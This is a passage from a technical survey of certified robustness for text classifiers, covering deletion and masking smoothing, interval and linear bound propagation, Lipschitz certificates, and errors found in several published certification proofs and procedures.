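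### Estimating the runner-up or assuming the worst

The masking condition above requires the top answer to keep more than half of the votes. It has no separate term for the runner-up, so it effectively assumes that a single rival gets all the remaining votes. This is true when there are only two labels, but with more, the remaining votes may be spread over several answers, and a separate bound on the runner-up can give a larger radius.

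Suppose the news item has four possible topics, and we know that "sports" gets 65% of the votes and no other topic gets more than 15%. If we assume that one rival could have all the remaining votes, $\Delta$ has to be below 0.15, and we can certify one changed word. If we use the 15% limit instead, $\Delta$ only has to be below 0.25, half the lead, and we can certify two. The difference is largest when the top answer has less than half of the votes. At 45% against 20%, the first method certifies nothing, but the second still certifies one word. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) makes this point for images with random noise, where heavy noise tends to spread the votes.

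This gain comes with looser bounds, because several estimates now have to be right at once. Delattre and colleagues' basic procedure uses the same copies to pick the two leading answers and to bound their shares. They divide $\alpha$ by the number of labels and give a counterexample showing that dividing it by two is not always enough. With 1,000 image categories, this makes the bounds noticeably looser, so they also propose grouping the unlikely categories and bounding each group as one. With a handful of text labels, the effect is small. Dividing an $\alpha$ of 0.05 by four lowers the bound in our 4,536-vote example from 0.900 to 0.898.

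*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) divides $\alpha$ by two, but it picks the leading answers on a separate batch and returns a radius of 0 if the two batches disagree. Halving is enough when the top answer is fixed in advance and the upper bound is the largest of the other answers' upper bounds, since this can't be lower than the true runner-up's bound. Levine and Feizi prove both kinds of certificate, but their experiments use the simpler one.

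Two radii for the same model can differ because one was calculated as if all the remaining votes went to a single rival label. This can matter for tasks with several labels, such as classifying news by topic, but it hardly matters for tasks with two, such as detecting spam or sorting reviews into positive and negative.

### The smoothing rate sets a ceiling

No model can do better than a vote share of 1 for the top answer and 0 for the runner-up. The fraction in the deletion formula is then $1/2$, and the radius is

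$$r_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor .$$

This cap depends only on the deletion rate. It is 3 words at 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. Masking has a similar cap, which is also 6 words for the 40-word item at a 90% masking rate.

We can learn little about how good a model is from a median radius equal to the cap. *CERT-ED* reports medians of 6 for Spam-assassin and LUN, which is the cap at a deletion rate of 90%. More than half of the texts in each set reach this cap, which requires a lead of at least 0.937 over the runner-up. A better base model could raise the radii of the other texts, but the median would stay at 6.

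On the smaller of its two malware-detection datasets, *RS-Del* reports median certified radii of 6, 13, 22 and 68 bytes at deletion rates of 90%, 95%, 97% and 99%. Each median is the largest radius the method can certify at that rate. At 99%, the median was also 68 bytes on the larger dataset, so the medians don't reflect the classifier's drop in accuracy from 98.1% on the smaller dataset to 86.9% on the larger.

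The cap can also be used to check published figures. At a masking rate of 40%, about 60% of the copies show any given word, so an attacker who changes one word can affect more than half of them. No vote share is then high enough to certify a radius of 1, even with the factor $\beta$. Yet Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 1 at this rate on AG-News, and at 20%, 30% and 40% on SST-2. A possible explanation is that their pseudocode raises $d$ until the condition fails and then returns that $d$ instead of the previous one. If the code behind the results did the same, every radius in their tables is one too large.

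*CERT-ED* reran the masking method, and the results fit this explanation. On AG-News, at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, the rerun gave medians of 2, 4 and 4, where Zeng and colleagues had reported 3, 5 and 5. The rerun used its own training and a larger test set, so the results don't prove the explanation. But the correct figure is probably four words for AG-News, instead of the five Zeng and colleagues report, and one word for SST-2 instead of two.

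### What a higher deletion rate costs

A higher deletion rate raises the cap on the certified radius but leaves the base model with less text. *CERT-ED* measures this trade-off on five datasets. Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy on unaltered texts in percent, followed by the median certified radius in words.

| Deletion rate | Cap | AG-News | IMDB | Spam-assassin | LUN | SatNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
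| 50% | 1 | 94.76 / 0 | 94.34 / 0 | 98.19 / 0 | 99.29 / 0 | 94.97 / 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 95.07 / 1 | 93.16 / 1 | 98.49 / 1 | 99.33 / 1 | 96.53 / 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 94.58 / 1 | 93.00 / 1 | 98.23 / 1 | 99.40 / 1 | 95.03 / 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.33 / 2 | 89.60 / 1 | 97.81 / 3 | 98.85 / 3 | 95.60 / 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.72 / 3 | 88.26 / 2 | 97.81 / 6 | 98.28 / 6 | 93.18 / 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.75 / 3 | 85.58 / 3 | 97.81 / 10 | 96.11 / 10 | 92.07 / 8 |
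| 99% | 68 | 25.05 / 0 | 68.02 / 6 | 84.19 / 25 | 86.89 / 19 | 85.81 / 16 |

The zeros in the first row come from sampling. At 50%, a radius of 1 needs a vote share of exactly 1, and a lower bound from a finite sample is always slightly below 1. At 60% and 70%, all five medians equal the cap, so readers cannot use these rows to tell an easy dataset from a hard one.

The loss of accuracy that comes with a larger radius varies a lot between tasks. For spam, raising the rate from 80% to 95% increases the median radius from 3 words to 10 with no loss of accuracy. For film reviews, the same change adds only two words to the median and lowers accuracy by four percentage points. An unprotected classifier got 93.47% of the reviews right, almost eight points more than the smoothed classifier with a median radius of 3 words. On SatNews, the smoothed classifiers are more accurate than the unprotected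 one (94.22%) at every rate up to 80%.

Raising the cap does not always raise the median. On AG-News, going from 90% to 95% more than doubles the cap and lowers accuracy by four points, but the median stays at 3. With about two words left in an average copy, the votes are too divided for the higher cap to raise the median. In Levine and Feizi's experiments on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the median rose and then fell as each copy kept more pixels. With 10 pixels kept, accuracy was 74.90% and the median radius was 0. With 45 pixels, accuracy was 96.72% and the median was 8. With 100 pixels, accuracy rose to 98.75%, but the median fell to 4 because each changed pixel appeared in more of the copies.

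At 99%, the AG-News classifier does no better than guessing among four topics. A 38-word item loses all its words with probability $0.99^{38}$, so 68% of its copies are empty. The base model has to give every empty copy the same answer, and this answer wins the vote whatever the item was about. The same happens to every text of up to 68 words, because $0.99^{68}$ is still just above one half. This length equals the cap because a certificate of radius 68 for a 68-word text covers every other text of that length, which is possible only if the classifier gives them all the same answer.

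Zeng and colleagues found a similar limit with masking. On the short sentences of SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.4% at a masking rate of 30% to 81.4% at 80%, and at 90% they could not train a working classifier. They suggest that masking at that rate probably hides all the words that carry the sentiment.

### Deletion rates that depend on the length

Using a single rate for all texts can leave very few words in short ones. At 90%, a 27-word news item keeps fewer than three words on average, while a 400-word email keeps 40. At this rate, *CERT-ED* reports an accuracy of 89.37% on the shortest quarter of AG-News items and 93.06% on the longest quarter. The unprotected classifier also did worse on short items, but by a smaller margin (93.62% against 95.88%).

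*AdaptDel* therefore raises the deletion rate for longer texts. In its experiments, a text of $|x|$ words has the rate

$$\psi(x)=\max\!\left(p_{\text{lb}},\,1-\frac{k}{|x|}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{lb}}$ is a minimum rate and $k$ is the number of words that a longer text keeps on average. If emails average 228 words and the minimum is 90%, $k$ is 22. Emails of up to 220 words keep the old rate and the old cap of 6. A 400-word email gets a rate of 94.5% and can reach a radius of up to 12.

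The proof becomes harder because inserting or deleting a word now also changes the deletion rate. When two texts can produce the same copy, the ratio of its probabilities under the two texts is no longer fixed but depends on how many words the copy has kept. The method considers the worst base model that fits the vote share, whose votes for the top answer come from the copies that lose the most probability when the text changes. To find the radius, it checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions at each total number of edits and stops at the first combination that could change the answer.

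Across four datasets, the variable rate raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two points. The gains were largest for long texts and for Spam-assassin and LUN, the two datasets whose text lengths are spread most evenly. With such a method, no single cap applies to the whole test set, and the average radius depends partly on how many long texts the set contains.

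## Computing a guarantee by bounding the network's output

Randomized smoothing needs only a classifier's predictions, while a second family of methods uses the network's weights to compute bounds on its scores over the whole perturbation set. If these bounds guarantee that the correct label always scores highest, no allowed change to the input can alter the prediction. The certificate has no failure probability and applies to the network itself rather than to a smoothed version of it.

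### Pushing a box through the network

Jia and colleagues certify their synonym sets with interval bound propagation, which finds a lowest and a highest possible value for every number the network computes. It starts from the word vectors. If $S(x,i)$ is the list of permitted words at position $i$ and $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector for word $w$, that coordinate must lie in the interval

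$$\Big[\min_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j,\ \max_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j\Big].$$

Together, these intervals form the smallest box around all the permitted vectors.

Suppose a review is the single word "good", which may become "great" or "fine". Each word has a vector $(x_1, x_2)$. The first layer computes $h_1=x_1-x_2$ and $h_2=x_1+x_2$. The output is $s=h_2-2h_1+0.5$, and the classifier answers "positive" if $s>0$.

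| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| great | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| fine | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Interval | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 | −0.5 to 5.5 |

To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, we use the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. For $s$ this gives $3-2\times2+0.5=-0.5$. The limit is below zero, so the method can't certify the review, even though all three words get a positive score. The calculation combines $h_2=3$, which only "good" produces, with $h_1=2$, which none of the words produces.

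### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Intervals record how far each number can vary, but not which numbers vary together. In a weighted sum, the widths of the inputs' intervals add up, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, even when the variations would cancel out.

Suppose we apply the first layer of the example four times, with no other operations in between. The intervals double in width each time, so a box with sides of 1 grows to one with sides of 16. But the four layers together only multiply each coordinate by $-4$, so the true width is 4. After eight layers, the interval is 256 wide and the true width is 16. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT because of the same exponential growth.

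Interval bounds therefore work best on shallow networks trained to keep the bounds narrow. Jia and colleagues include the worst-case loss allowed by the intervals in the training objective. They also let training adjust the word vectors so that the permitted words fit in a smaller box. Without this adjustment, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set. The final network reached the 74.2% reported earlier, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, against 89% with ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack program took more than three hours on the same reviews.

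### Adding a radius to interval bounds

Jia and colleagues' synonym sets have no radius, so the 74.2% has none either.

In their 2019 work on typos and synonyms, Huang and colleagues do limit the number of changes. Write $x_0$ for the vectors of the original sentence and $p^{(m)}$ for those of the $m$-th variant with a single substitution. For up to $\delta$ substitutions, they take $x_0$ and all the points

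$$x_0+\delta\,(p^{(m)}-x_0)$$

and certify the region that these points span. A sentence with $\delta$ substitutions at different positions is the average of $\delta$ such points, so it lies inside the region. The largest $\delta$ that passes is then a certified radius, counted in substitutions from the permitted list.

This method also gives tighter intervals because it runs each point through the first layer before drawing a box. In our example with $\delta=1$, $h_1$ then lies between 0 and 1, the lower limit of $s$ rises to 1.5, and the review passes.

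### Certifying a ball around a word's vector

Transformers are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that can both vary. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lets the vectors of one or two words move anywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their original values, and looks for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which it can prove that the label stays the same.

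They bound each number in the network between two linear functions of the input instead of two constants, which lets some variations cancel. In our example, $s$ equals $-x_1+3x_2+0.5$, which is at least 0.5 everywhere in the box, so the review passes. For a product $ab$ whose factors have lower limits $a_L$ and $b_L$, they use the fact that $(a-a_L)(b-b_L)$ can't be negative. Rearranging gives a linear lower bound:

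$$ab\ \ge\ b_L a+a_L b-a_L b_L .$$

The table below gives their results for changing one word in Yelp reviews, averaged over ten correctly classified sentences. The last column is the distance to the nearest word that changes the label, which they found by trying every word in the vocabulary.

| Transformer layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word |
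|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

With three layers, the radius from linear bounds is about a hundred million times the radius from intervals. Both radii are for the same network, so the difference comes entirely from the proofs. It's harder to say how loose the linear bounds are, because a point that isn't any word's vector might change the label at a smaller distance than the nearest label-changing word. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly.

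*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) describes the region with a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move by a limited amount. Numbers that depend on the same direction move together, so variations can again cancel. The paper's method, DeepT, certified average radii 28 times as large as the previous best. DeepT can also certify a long text against synonyms for every word, which gives a pass or fail for the whole set, as with Jia and colleagues.

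A radius of 0.483 is a distance between word vectors. It covers replacing the chosen word with any word whose vector lies within that distance, which may be many words or none. As with *Text-CRS*, the unit depends on the embedding. If we multiply all word vectors by ten and have the network divide them by ten as its first step, every prediction stays the same but every radius becomes ten times as large. To get a result in words, we would have to list the words within the radius and say how many positions may change at once. The guarantee does not cover insertions and deletions, as *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out.

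### A radius from the score margin

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, gives a radius in character edits. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let $f_y(x)$ be the score of the predicted label $y$, and let $G_{y,\hat y}$ limit how far one edit can move its lead over another label $\hat y$. The certified radius is the number of edits needed to use up the smallest lead, rounded down:

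$$R(x)=\min_{\hat y\ne y}\left\lfloor\frac{f_y(x)-f_{\hat y}(x)}{G_{y,\hat y}}\right\rfloor .$$

The classifier turns each character into a vector and slides a set of filters along the text. It then replaces negative results with zero, adds up the results over all positions and calculates a score for each label. For one such convolutional layer,

$$G_{y,\hat y}=\lVert w_{\hat y}-w_y\rVert\cdot M(K)\cdot M(E).$$

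$M(E)$ is the most that one edit can change the character vectors, either the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors. $M(K)$ is the sum of the sizes of the filter's weights over all its positions, because a character passes through each position as the filter slides. The first factor uses the weights $w$ of the two labels to convert the resulting change into a change in the lead.

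During training, each layer's output is divided by its constant, which keeps $G$ at or below 1. A lead of 2.7 then gives a radius of at least 2, and computing it takes a single run of the network. The news classifier mentioned earlier was trained this way on AG-News. Its accuracy was 74.80% on unaltered texts, and its certified accuracy was 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two.

The constraint lowers accuracy a lot. With ordinary training on SST-2, the same kind of network classified 87.2% of the validation sentences correctly, but $G$ was 129 and the method certified none of them. With the constraint, accuracy was 66.6% and certified accuracy at one edit was 7.2%. Adding layers lowered both further.

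### An error in the proof for insertions and deletions

The formula for $G$ is correct for substitutions but can fail for insertions and deletions. One counterexample uses a single filter of ten weights that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$, with the letter A represented by 1 and B by 0. For the text BABABABABAABABABABAB, the filter's outputs add up to 35 after negative values are set to zero. Inserting one B in the middle raises the total to 50, and this change of 15 exceeds the formula's maximum of 10.

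An insertion shifts every later character by one place. Where the filter spans the insertion, many characters are therefore multiplied by a different weight, but the formula counts only the effect of the new character. The proof treats convolution incorrectly because it aligns the original and edited texts separately for each filter weight, when a single alignment has to work for all of them.

The figures of 38.80% and 13.93% are therefore proven only for substitutions, though they may still be true for all edits. The researchers exhaustively checked one-edit variants, and the share of texts that survived was higher than the certified share on every dataset. This is reassuring, but totals can't confirm each certificate. An exhaustive check at two edits would have taken too long.

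### Weak proofs and weak models

The exhaustive check also lets us distinguish a weak proof from a weak model. The table gives percentages at one character edit for the most accurate LipsLev-trained model on each dataset. Fake-News consists of long articles, and the researchers tested only 50 of them.

| Dataset | Unaltered texts | Correct on every variant | Certified by intervals | Certified by LipsLev |
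|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 |
| SST-2 | 69.95 | 48.78 | 16.06 | 14.57 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 |
| Fake-News | 100.00 | 86.67 | 85.33 | 85.33 |

On IMDB, the same model has a certified accuracy of 61.50% or 31.37%, depending on which proof is used. It correctly classifies every variant of 67.43% of the reviews, so the lower figure alone could make it seem more fragile than it is. On AG-News, LipsLev fails to certify about 23 percentage points of true robustness. The model itself is also weak, misclassifying a quarter of the unaltered news items.

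Interval bounds were no faster than the exhaustive check here, because they required running most of the network on every variant. On AG-News they took about 32 seconds per text, compared with 0.01 seconds for LipsLev.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared LipsLev with the random-deletion smoothing from *RS-Del*. At one edit, smoothing certified only 4.60% of the texts on AG-News, but on SST-2 it certified 22.40%, more than LipsLev's 14.57%. Smoothing took about half a second to two seconds per text. The comparison probably understates what smoothing can do, because it applied smoothing to models trained for LipsLev instead of models trained on texts with deletions. LipsLev's formula applies only to a particular kind of convolutional network.

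### Larger language models

Extending these bounds to current language models is difficult. Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so researchers have to change the architecture or bound the network only near a given input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) changes the architecture. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required raising the upper bound on the constant to $10^{264}$, which would make any radius calculated from it practically zero.

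Bounds near a single input still loosen with depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether findings about a network's inner workings also hold for nearby inputs. On a small four-layer transformer, passing bounds from layer to layer certified 12.5% of the cases at layer 2 and none at layer 3. Approximating all the earlier layers with a single linear function recovered the lost cases, but the method estimates the approximation's error from 30 sampled points, which could miss the worst case.

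Other recent work gives guarantees in different units. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) verifies transformers that classify text, but its radius is a distance $\varepsilon$ between vectors. *WARP* (2026) divides a score margin by a Lipschitz constant, much like LipsLev, and obtains a radius around a vector inside the network. *BEAVER* (2025) offers deterministic guarantees for large language models, but they concern the output. According to *Veriphi* (2026), *BEAVER* explores the texts a model can generate and checks them against a constraint, which is a different task from proving that an answer stays the same when the input changes.

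The October 2026 tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* still describes LipsLev as a first step in bringing Lipschitz certificates to text. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) describes formal verification as computationally intractable for large language models and instead proposes statistical estimates, which do not provide an absolute guarantee.

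## Checking that the guarantee covers the system as it runs

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function, but the deployed system is a program that may compute something slightly different. The usual proof for images assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) exploits this rounding to build a simple classifier that receives wrong certificates. Random masking is less exposed to this problem because each word is either hidden or visible, but some methods for text depart from their proofs in larger ways.

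A copy that hides every changed word is the same for the original and the altered text. The masking proof relies on this to show that an attacker can affect only a share $\Delta$ of the copies. In the earlier example, a 40-word news item with four visible words per copy and a vote share of 0.90 had a certified radius of 4.

### An average where the proof needs a worst case

Zeng and colleagues get larger radii by multiplying $\Delta$ by a factor $\beta$. Let $D$ be the set of positions that the attacker changes and $c$ the right answer. Then

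$$\beta_D=\Pr[\text{the base model votes for } c \mid \text{the copy shows a word in } D],$$

where the copies come from the original text. A copy that already had a wrong vote has no correct vote to lose, so the vote share of $c$ falls by at most $\beta_D\Delta$. This part of the argument is right.

The problem is how Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$. A certificate must hold whichever words the attacker picks, so it needs the largest $\beta_D$ over all sets of $d$ positions. For five words out of 40, there are 658,008 such sets. Zeng and colleagues instead estimate an average over randomly chosen sets, then replace that average with the overall vote share because they find the two are very close.

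The close match gives no information about attackers. Every copy shows the same number of words, so a random set of positions is equally likely to hit any copy. The average of $\beta_D$ over all sets therefore equals the vote share exactly for every base model, including one that is easy to fool.

If we set $\beta$ to the vote share $p$, the condition $p-\beta\Delta>0.5$ becomes $p(1-\Delta)>0.5$. The table compares the two conditions for the news item, treating the vote share as known exactly.

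| Changed words | Vote share needed with $\beta=1$ | Vote share needed with $\beta=p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.619 |
| 3 | 0.777 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 0.855 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.985 |

At a vote share of 0.90, the radius rises from 4 to 5, but we can construct a case where 5 is wrong. Suppose the item contains five football terms, and the base model answers "sports" on every copy that shows at least one of them. These copies make up 42.7% of the total, and $\beta_D=1$ for this set of words. On the other copies, the model answers "sports" about 83% of the time and "business" otherwise, which brings the overall share for "sports" to 0.90. The attacker then replaces the five football terms with financial ones, and the model answers "business" on every copy that shows at least one of those. The share for "sports" drops to $0.900-0.427=0.473$,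 and the label changes to "business".

The example doesn't have to be this extreme. If the new words turn every vote they touch, any set of five words with $\beta_D$ above 0.937 is enough. Attack programs search for the words that matter most to the prediction, and copies that show those words are the most likely to have voted correctly. $\beta$ is a conditional probability, so it can equal 1, although Zeng and colleagues write that it is far less than 1 by definition. Unless someone can prove a smaller upper bound for every set of positions, the safe value is 1, which Levine and Feizi used.

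Later methods also use the factor. Zhang and colleagues follow Zeng and colleagues' certification procedure in their self-denoising study. In *CluCERT*, Wang and colleagues define a similar factor $\gamma$ as a worst case over all texts and masks, but then set it to the vote share too. They justify this by assuming that the base model's vote is roughly independent of whether a copy shows a changed word, but an attacker will choose the words for which this is least true. There is a further gap with more than two labels, because their condition lets the runner-up's share rise by only $\gamma\Delta$, while an attacker may be able to turn every copy that shows a changed word into a vote for the runner-up.

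### A loop that returns the first failing radius

The published pseudocode contains the off-by-one error suspected earlier. The procedure starts at $d=0$, raises $d$ while the condition holds, and returns the first value at which the condition fails. Zeng and colleagues printed the same loop in the 2021 preprint and the 2023 journal version, and the text in both describes it the same way. For the news item, the printed procedure would return 6, which is one more than the largest radius that passes with $\beta=p$ and two more than the safe bound.

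The program that produced the results may differ from the pseudocode, but if it contains the same loop, that would explain the impossible medians noted earlier. We know of no published correction or reply about the loop or $\beta$.

This mistake is easy to make. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues vary the deletion rate with text length. Their printed loop also returns the failing radius, although their text describes returning the previous one. A simple test is to give the certification code a unanimous vote and check whether the result exceeds the largest radius possible at that masking or deletion rate. For a 40-word text with four visible words, the largest possible radius is 6, so a result of 7 would reveal the error.

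### Settings chosen for each input

Each masking rate defines a different smoothed classifier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one could try several rates on a text and use the one that certifies it. If a deployed system does this by always answering with the rate that gives the largest radius, its certificate for the original text covers only the classifier at that rate, and a different classifier may answer the altered text.

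This made-up example shows how this can go wrong. A 40-word review has two possible labels, and the system can hide 90% or 95% of its words. Each cell gives the majority label, its vote share and the radius from the safe bound.

| | 90% hidden | 95% hidden | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | positive, 0.90, radius 4 | negative, 0.65, radius 3 | positive |
| One word changed | positive, 0.80, radius 3 | negative, 0.70, radius 4 | negative |

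The changed word appears in 10% of the copies at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one, so these shifts in the votes are possible. Neither classifier changes its answer, and both certificates are correct. But the system changes its answer after one edit, even though the stated radius is 4.

Each bound is estimated from samples, so it can also be wrong by chance. If someone tries nine rates on a text with $\alpha=0.05$ for each and keeps the best result, the chance that at least one of the nine bounds is wrong can be as high as 45%. Zhang and colleagues' rule also uses the vote share of the correct label, but a deployed system has no access to that label.

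They avoid most of this in their experiments by choosing one rate for each perturbation scale on separate validation data and using it for every test text. Each point on their certified accuracy curve therefore describes one fixed classifier, but the classifier can change from point to point. On AG-News, the denoising method hides 50% of the words at a scale of 1% and 90% at scales of 7% and above. Because the curve combines results from different classifiers, the area under it is not the average certified radius of any one of them.

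When half the words are visible, one changed word appears in half of the copies, and no vote share is high enough to certify the prediction against that change. The guarantee at 1%, the smallest scale, can therefore cover only texts so short that 1% of their words rounds down to zero.

A system may adapt its settings to the input if the proof accounts for the settings it would use on every neighbouring input. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, make this point for images with random noise, and show that earlier methods that varied the noise had no valid guarantee. They also calculate how much the noise level can vary. For small colour photographs with a vote share of 0.999, a neighbour whose noise level is below 95.3% of the original's cannot be certified, however close it is. For larger photographs the limit is 99.4%.

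Some image methods instead keep the ordinary certificate and correct each new certificate to agree with those already issued. Huang and colleagues point out that each output then depends on earlier ones, and that errors may carry over from one output to the next.

*AdaptDel* takes the stricter approach of computing its bounds with the neighbour's own deletion rate. If the rate could follow any rule, this would require checking the neighbours one by one. *AdaptDel* avoids this by making the rate depend only on the text's length. A certificate that covers only substitutions needs no new proof for a length-dependent masking rate, because substitutions don't change the length and so every text in the perturbation set gets the same rate.

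### Shortening the text before the vote

*CluCERT* adds several steps to the voting procedure. A language model first ranks the words of the input by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. The method then makes copies of this shortened text, hiding a random part of each and replacing the hidden words with similar ones. It discards copies whose meaning seems too far from the original, groups the rest by meaning, and counts only the votes in the largest group.

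As Wang and colleagues state, the certified radius applies to the shortened text, but the attacker edits the full text. A radius of 2 on the shortened text is a radius of 2 on the full text only if each word changed in the full text changes at most one word that the ranking step passes on.

Changing one word of the input can change several words of the text that the certificate covers, because the language model ranks each word in light of the others. Suppose the model keeps three words of "a long film that moved me yesterday", namely "film moved yesterday". If an attacker replaces "long" with "dreadful", the model keeps "dreadful film moved" instead. All three positions now differ, so a certified radius of 2 doesn't protect against this one-word change.

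If changing one input word provably never alters more than $c$ positions of the shortened text, a radius of $r$ on the shortened text gives a radius of at least $\lfloor r/c\rfloor$ on the input. Keeping the first 50 words has $c=1$. Deleting every word on a fixed list of common words can alter many positions, because if an attacker replaces "the" with a word that is not on the list, the shortened text gains a word and all the later words shift. An edit-distance certificate would count that as one insertion, so it would carry over to the input unchanged. For a ranking by a language model, Wang and colleagues give no bound on $c$. They also note that the ranking step's output can vary with the choice of prompt. If the same input can be shortened in different ways, even an unchanged text may not get the same certificate twice.

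### Replacements that reveal the hidden word

Filling the gaps before the base model votes can help, because language models usually process complete sentences. Whether the proof still holds depends on where the replacement words come from.

Wang and colleagues' formal definition is safe on this point because its replacement step takes only the masked text as input. In their example and implementation, however, choosing the replacements requires access to the hidden words. The example replaces the hidden words B and D with substitutes, B′ and D′. The implementation finds substitutes in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and among words with similar vectors.

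The proof then fails at its central step, the claim that two texts produce the same copy whenever the visible positions contain no changed word. Suppose an attacker changes "the film was good" to "the film was terrible". If a copy hides the last word, the method might turn the original into "the film was great" and the altered version into "the film was awful". The base model can distinguish these copies as easily as if nothing had been hidden.

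For the 40-word news item, the proof assumes that changing one word leaves 90% of the copies identical. When synonyms replace the hidden words, one change may leave no copies identical, and the vote share could fall from 0.90 to 0. This is much worse than the error with $\beta$, which reduces the example's radius by one word. No radius that *CluCERT* computes this way is a proven guarantee against arbitrary word substitutions, although the classifier may still be robust in practice.

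*SAFER* replaces words with random synonyms, but its guarantee covers only attackers who choose from its synonym table. It doesn't cover changing "good" to "terrible", for example, because the two aren't synonyms. *CluCERT* uses a similar kind of replacement, but its perturbation set allows any word.

The synonym lookup, which breaks the proof in this implementation, is also the main reason for *CluCERT*'s speed. Wang and colleagues report that *CluCERT* runs about 6.8 times as fast as the self-denoising method, mostly because it doesn't use a language model to fill the gaps.

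### Counting only some of the votes

The Clopper-Pearson bound requires independent copies that each have the same probability of voting for the answer. *CluCERT* applies it to the votes that remain after filtering. Those votes do not meet these conditions, because the groups depend on all the copies drawn, and so whether one copy remains depends on the others.

Even a perfect estimate would be an estimate of the wrong quantity. The theorem limits how far an attacker can move the vote share among all copies, and says nothing about the share within the largest group. Suppose 1,000 copies of a review fall into these groups:

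| Group | Copies | "Positive" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 480 | 20 |
| B | 450 | 10 | 440 |
| Others | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Group A is the largest, and 96% of its votes are "positive". With four visible words out of 40, a lower bound from these 500 votes would give a radius of 5. But across all the copies, only 51.5% of the votes are "positive", which is too close to one half to certify anything. An attacker who changes one word affects about 100 copies. If the change moves 30 of them from group A to group B, B becomes the largest group and the answer changes to "negative".

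*CluCERT*'s other filter compares each copy with the full input and drops those below a similarity threshold. This also leaks information, because if an attacker changes a word, the comparison changes for every copy, including those in which the word is hidden.

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem to support clustering. It assumes that clustering raises the top answer's vote share and lowers the others by at least some amount, and concludes that the certified radius grows. The assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and a larger computed radius is no use if the bound used to compute it doesn't apply to filtered votes. The stated result is also too strong, because the proof adds a term that is rounded down to an integer and can be zero, in which case the radius may not grow.

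To discard poor copies safely, the filter must evaluate each copy separately, using only the masked text, and rejected copies must stay in the total as abstentions. Suppose that 70% of the copies vote "positive", 10% vote "negative" and the filter rejects 20%. The attacker can turn touched "positive" votes into "negative" ones, so $\Delta$ must stay below half the lead, which is 0.30. Leaving sampling error aside, this certifies three words in our example. Removing the rejected copies from the total would raise the "positive" share to 87.5% and appear to certify four.

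### What makes a denoising step safe

A denoising step preserves the guarantee if it uses only the words that were kept. The self-denoising method of Zhang and colleagues meets this condition. A language model fills the gaps in the masked text and then classifies the completed text. We can treat these two steps as one base model whose input is the masked text. When a masked copy hides all the changed words, that input is the same for the original and the altered text, so the masking proof applies unchanged.

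The certificate remains valid even if the language model fills in the wrong words. Completing "the film was ____" with "terrible" when the hidden word was "good" may make the vote wrong and the radius smaller. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to verify the words the model fills in, although Wang and colleagues criticise the method for lacking this check. Comparing the completed text with the original would undermine the guarantee, because it would bring back information about the hidden words.

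*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents the later version of the method, which fills the gaps at low masking rates and removes them at high ones, switching at 60%. This also preserves the guarantee, because the choice depends on the masking rate and not on the text. The guarantee would not hold if the choice depended on the full input.

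Good denoising can raise the vote share and therefore the radius. On AG-News, at a scale of 5%, Ji and colleagues report that denoising improves certified accuracy over plain masking by 26.3%. The model in this comparison had not been trained on masked texts, so plain masking was at a disadvantage. The denoising step is sound, but the reported certificates rely on Zeng and colleagues' procedure, so the figures need recalculating with $\beta=1$ before we can treat them as guarantees.

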